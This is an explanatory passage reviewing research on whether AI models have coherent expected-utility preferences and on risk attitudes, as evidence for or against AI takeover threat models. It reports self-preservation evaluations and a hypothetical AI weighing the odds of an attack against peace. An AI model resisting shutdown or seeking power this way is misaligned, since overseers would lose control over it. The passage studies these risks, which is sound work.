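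*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of systems available up to mid-2025. It rated self-preservation "weakly plausible", meaning that the supporting evidence has serious limitations. None of the studies scored highly on whether its results would carry over to real use. It may be impossible to fix this weakness responsibly for the most dangerous behaviour, because a fully realistic test would give the AI a real opportunity to do harm.

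### Does a utility function fit a model's choices?

Self-preservation tests reveal what a model does in one situation, but an expected-utility maximiser should have preferences that fit together across many. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Because models sometimes change their answers, the researchers gave each outcome a utility that varies around an average. If outcome x has average utility μ(x) and variance σ²(x), the probability that the model chooses x over y is

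Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. The largest ones preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1% of sampled triples. Their utility for a lottery was also closer to the average utility of its prizes, as the theory requires. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

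Some results conflict with the models of takeover. Larger language models generally gave low utility to outcomes in which an AI gained coercive power. They also discounted money hyperbolically, dividing a reward n periods away by roughly 1 + kn instead of multiplying it by γⁿ. Under hyperbolic discounting, an endless stream of equal rewards has no finite value, so the formula r/(1−γ) does not apply. The experiment only covered delays of up to five years, so it is weak evidence about how a model would value an unlimited future.

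Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested the same kind of preferences more strictly. They took 100 of the outcomes and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most desirable. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B. So when it compares each of the seven versions with the same alternative, it should never choose a better version less often than a worse one. On average, only 59.5% of the comparisons passed this test. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning on, reached 80.1%.

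The models recognised the better version 97% of the time when they compared two versions directly, so confusion about the wording does not explain the failures. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, though reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score from 41.3% to 58.6%. The test is strict: a model fails if it chooses one version 10 times out of 20 and a slightly better one 9 times. In nearly every case, the models generally chose a version more often as it improved, so they seem to have a rough ranking of outcomes with many local contradictions.

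Numerical judgements have a similar problem. Someone who would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another should pay $10 to exchange the second for the first. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) concluded that no single utility function could faithfully summarise such answers from language models. They asked the models what a person would want, so the result is less direct evidence about the models' own goals.

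### Preferences that do not motivate

An AI could rank outcomes consistently and still do nothing to bring about the ones it prefers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and these correctly predicted 94.4% of further choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

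Judges who did not know which prize was offered preferred work done for the high-ranked prize 51.2% of the time, no better than chance. The models could have done better, because judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time when the prompt simply urged them to make an effort. The models did worse work when it served a harmful cause.

This result casts some doubt on Forethought's proposal to pay AIs for cooperation, which relies on an AI working for what it wants. But the prizes in the experiment were policies or lives saved, and the models received nothing to spend. An AI trained with real payments might respond differently. The result also weakens the more alarming reading of *Utility Engineering*, since a model may rank an outcome highly in a questionnaire without tending to pursue it.

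### How language models treat risk

A risk-neutral AI might attempt a takeover that a risk-averse one would consider too risky. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compared the choices of 20 models with those of a hypothetical agent that maximises its average payoff. The leading reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, matched this agent closely, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. The conversational models had correlations below 0.5, and their choices changed with the order and wording of the options. Comparisons between related models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning explains much of the difference.

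In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) found the same trend over time. They offered models an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing, and measured the guaranteed amount at which each model would stop gambling. The gamble is worth 10 tokens on average, so GPT-4.1 was cautious in switching at 7.57. GPT-5.1 switched at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which counts as risk-neutral on the test's scale. The researchers think newer models give steadier answers because they calculate the expected value. They were surprised that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol often did this even when the scenario included legal or moral constraints.

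Anthropic's recent models are an exception. Claude Opus 5 was more cautious and its answers depended more on the situation, while Claude Opus 5.5 often refused to choose. More capable models therefore do not necessarily become risk-neutral.

Larger sums made the leading models more cautious. When a gamble paid either $5 million or $15 million, GPT-5.6 Sol valued it at about 8% less than its $10 million average, and Claude Sonnet 5 at about 24% less. An agent that starts with nothing and has square-root utility would value it at 6.7% less. An agent with Forethought's exponential utility function with α = 0.01 would value it at only about $69 more than the $5 million minimum. So the caution these models already have is much too weak to make them prefer a small wage to a chance of gaining the universe.

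Some evidence suggests that a model's attitude to risk carries over from one task to another. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) found that, in all three tasks, models chose more cautiously when they judged the risk to be higher, though some reacted more strongly than others. But Mikaelson and colleagues tested only lotteries with even chances, whereas takeover could involve a small chance of an enormous gain. They also acknowledge that answers about lotteries may not predict what an agent does when it has something real to win.

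### Must a capable AI maximise expected utility?

Present models fit expected utility theory only roughly, but future ones might fit it better. The usual argument for expecting this, from Omohundro, is that violating the theory's axioms leaves an AI open to exploitation, so a capable AI would correct itself. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* sets out this argument at length.

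Bales (2023) argues in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* that this reasoning fails. Harris explains in *Summary* that the reasoning needs three claims: that AI will avoid exploitation, that avoiding exploitation means maximising expected utility, and that people can predict what an expected-utility maximiser will do. Predicting the AI's behaviour would also require knowing its goal, because the axioms of expected utility theory allow any goal.

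An AI might tolerate some risk of exploitation because, as Bostrom noted, removing an inconsistency may not be worth the effort. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites Bales for the view that behaving like a maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and only limited benefits.

The dispute over whether an agent can avoid exploitation without maximising expected utility is mostly about completeness, the axiom that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose an AI has a full battery and prefers it to a slightly drained one, but cannot rank either against a solar panel. It might swap the full battery for the panel, then the panel for the drained battery, and lose charge for nothing. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) uses this kind of argument to defend completeness, transitivity and independence as requirements of rationality.

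But the AI could follow a rule of never accepting something worse than an option it has already given up. It would then keep the solar panel, and nobody could exploit it in this way. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that the case for completeness depends on an assumption about the agent's choices that is probably false. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that the philosopher Petersen has worked out a more general rule that protects agents with incomplete preferences from every such trap.

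Defenders can reply that an agent with no preference between two things has no reason to refuse a swap, so a clever trader can still lead it through a cycle of trades. This is a good objection if the agent considers each trade separately, but an agent that remembers what it gave up has a reason to refuse.

Training may also fail to push an AI towards maximisation. *Absolutist AI* (2023) considers systems trained to obey absolute constraints. Their training rewards keeping to the constraints as well as good outcomes, whereas the exploitation argument assumes that training rewards only good outcomes. An AI that gave up a constraint to avoid a bad trade would therefore not earn more reward.

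Grace (2022) doubts that developers will want maximisers, in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (AI Impacts). A system might run a shop or tidy a house by following a huge number of learned responses, without looking for strange new ways to reach its goal. Customers might prefer such a system, just as employers often prefer people who follow rules to those who help the company succeed in unforeseen ways. Grace accepts that inconsistency puts some pressure on an AI to change, but questions how strong the pressure is and where it leads. An AI that corrected one contradiction in its preferences might create another.

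Grace's argument is only partly reassuring. She notes that humans are not exact maximisers either, but are already close enough to be alarming. An AI could estimate its chance of winning, compare the expected result of fighting with that of peace, and attack, even if its preferences about paintings and parrots were circular.

Developers might also make AIs more consistent on purpose. In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) proposes penalising a model during training whenever its answers to invented choice problems violate the axioms. This method requires no human feedback. Ajayi and colleagues also suggest using their test as a training signal, because people cannot trust an agent whose values change from one situation to the next. Consistency would make an AI with good goals more reliable, but it would also help an AI with bad goals pursue them.
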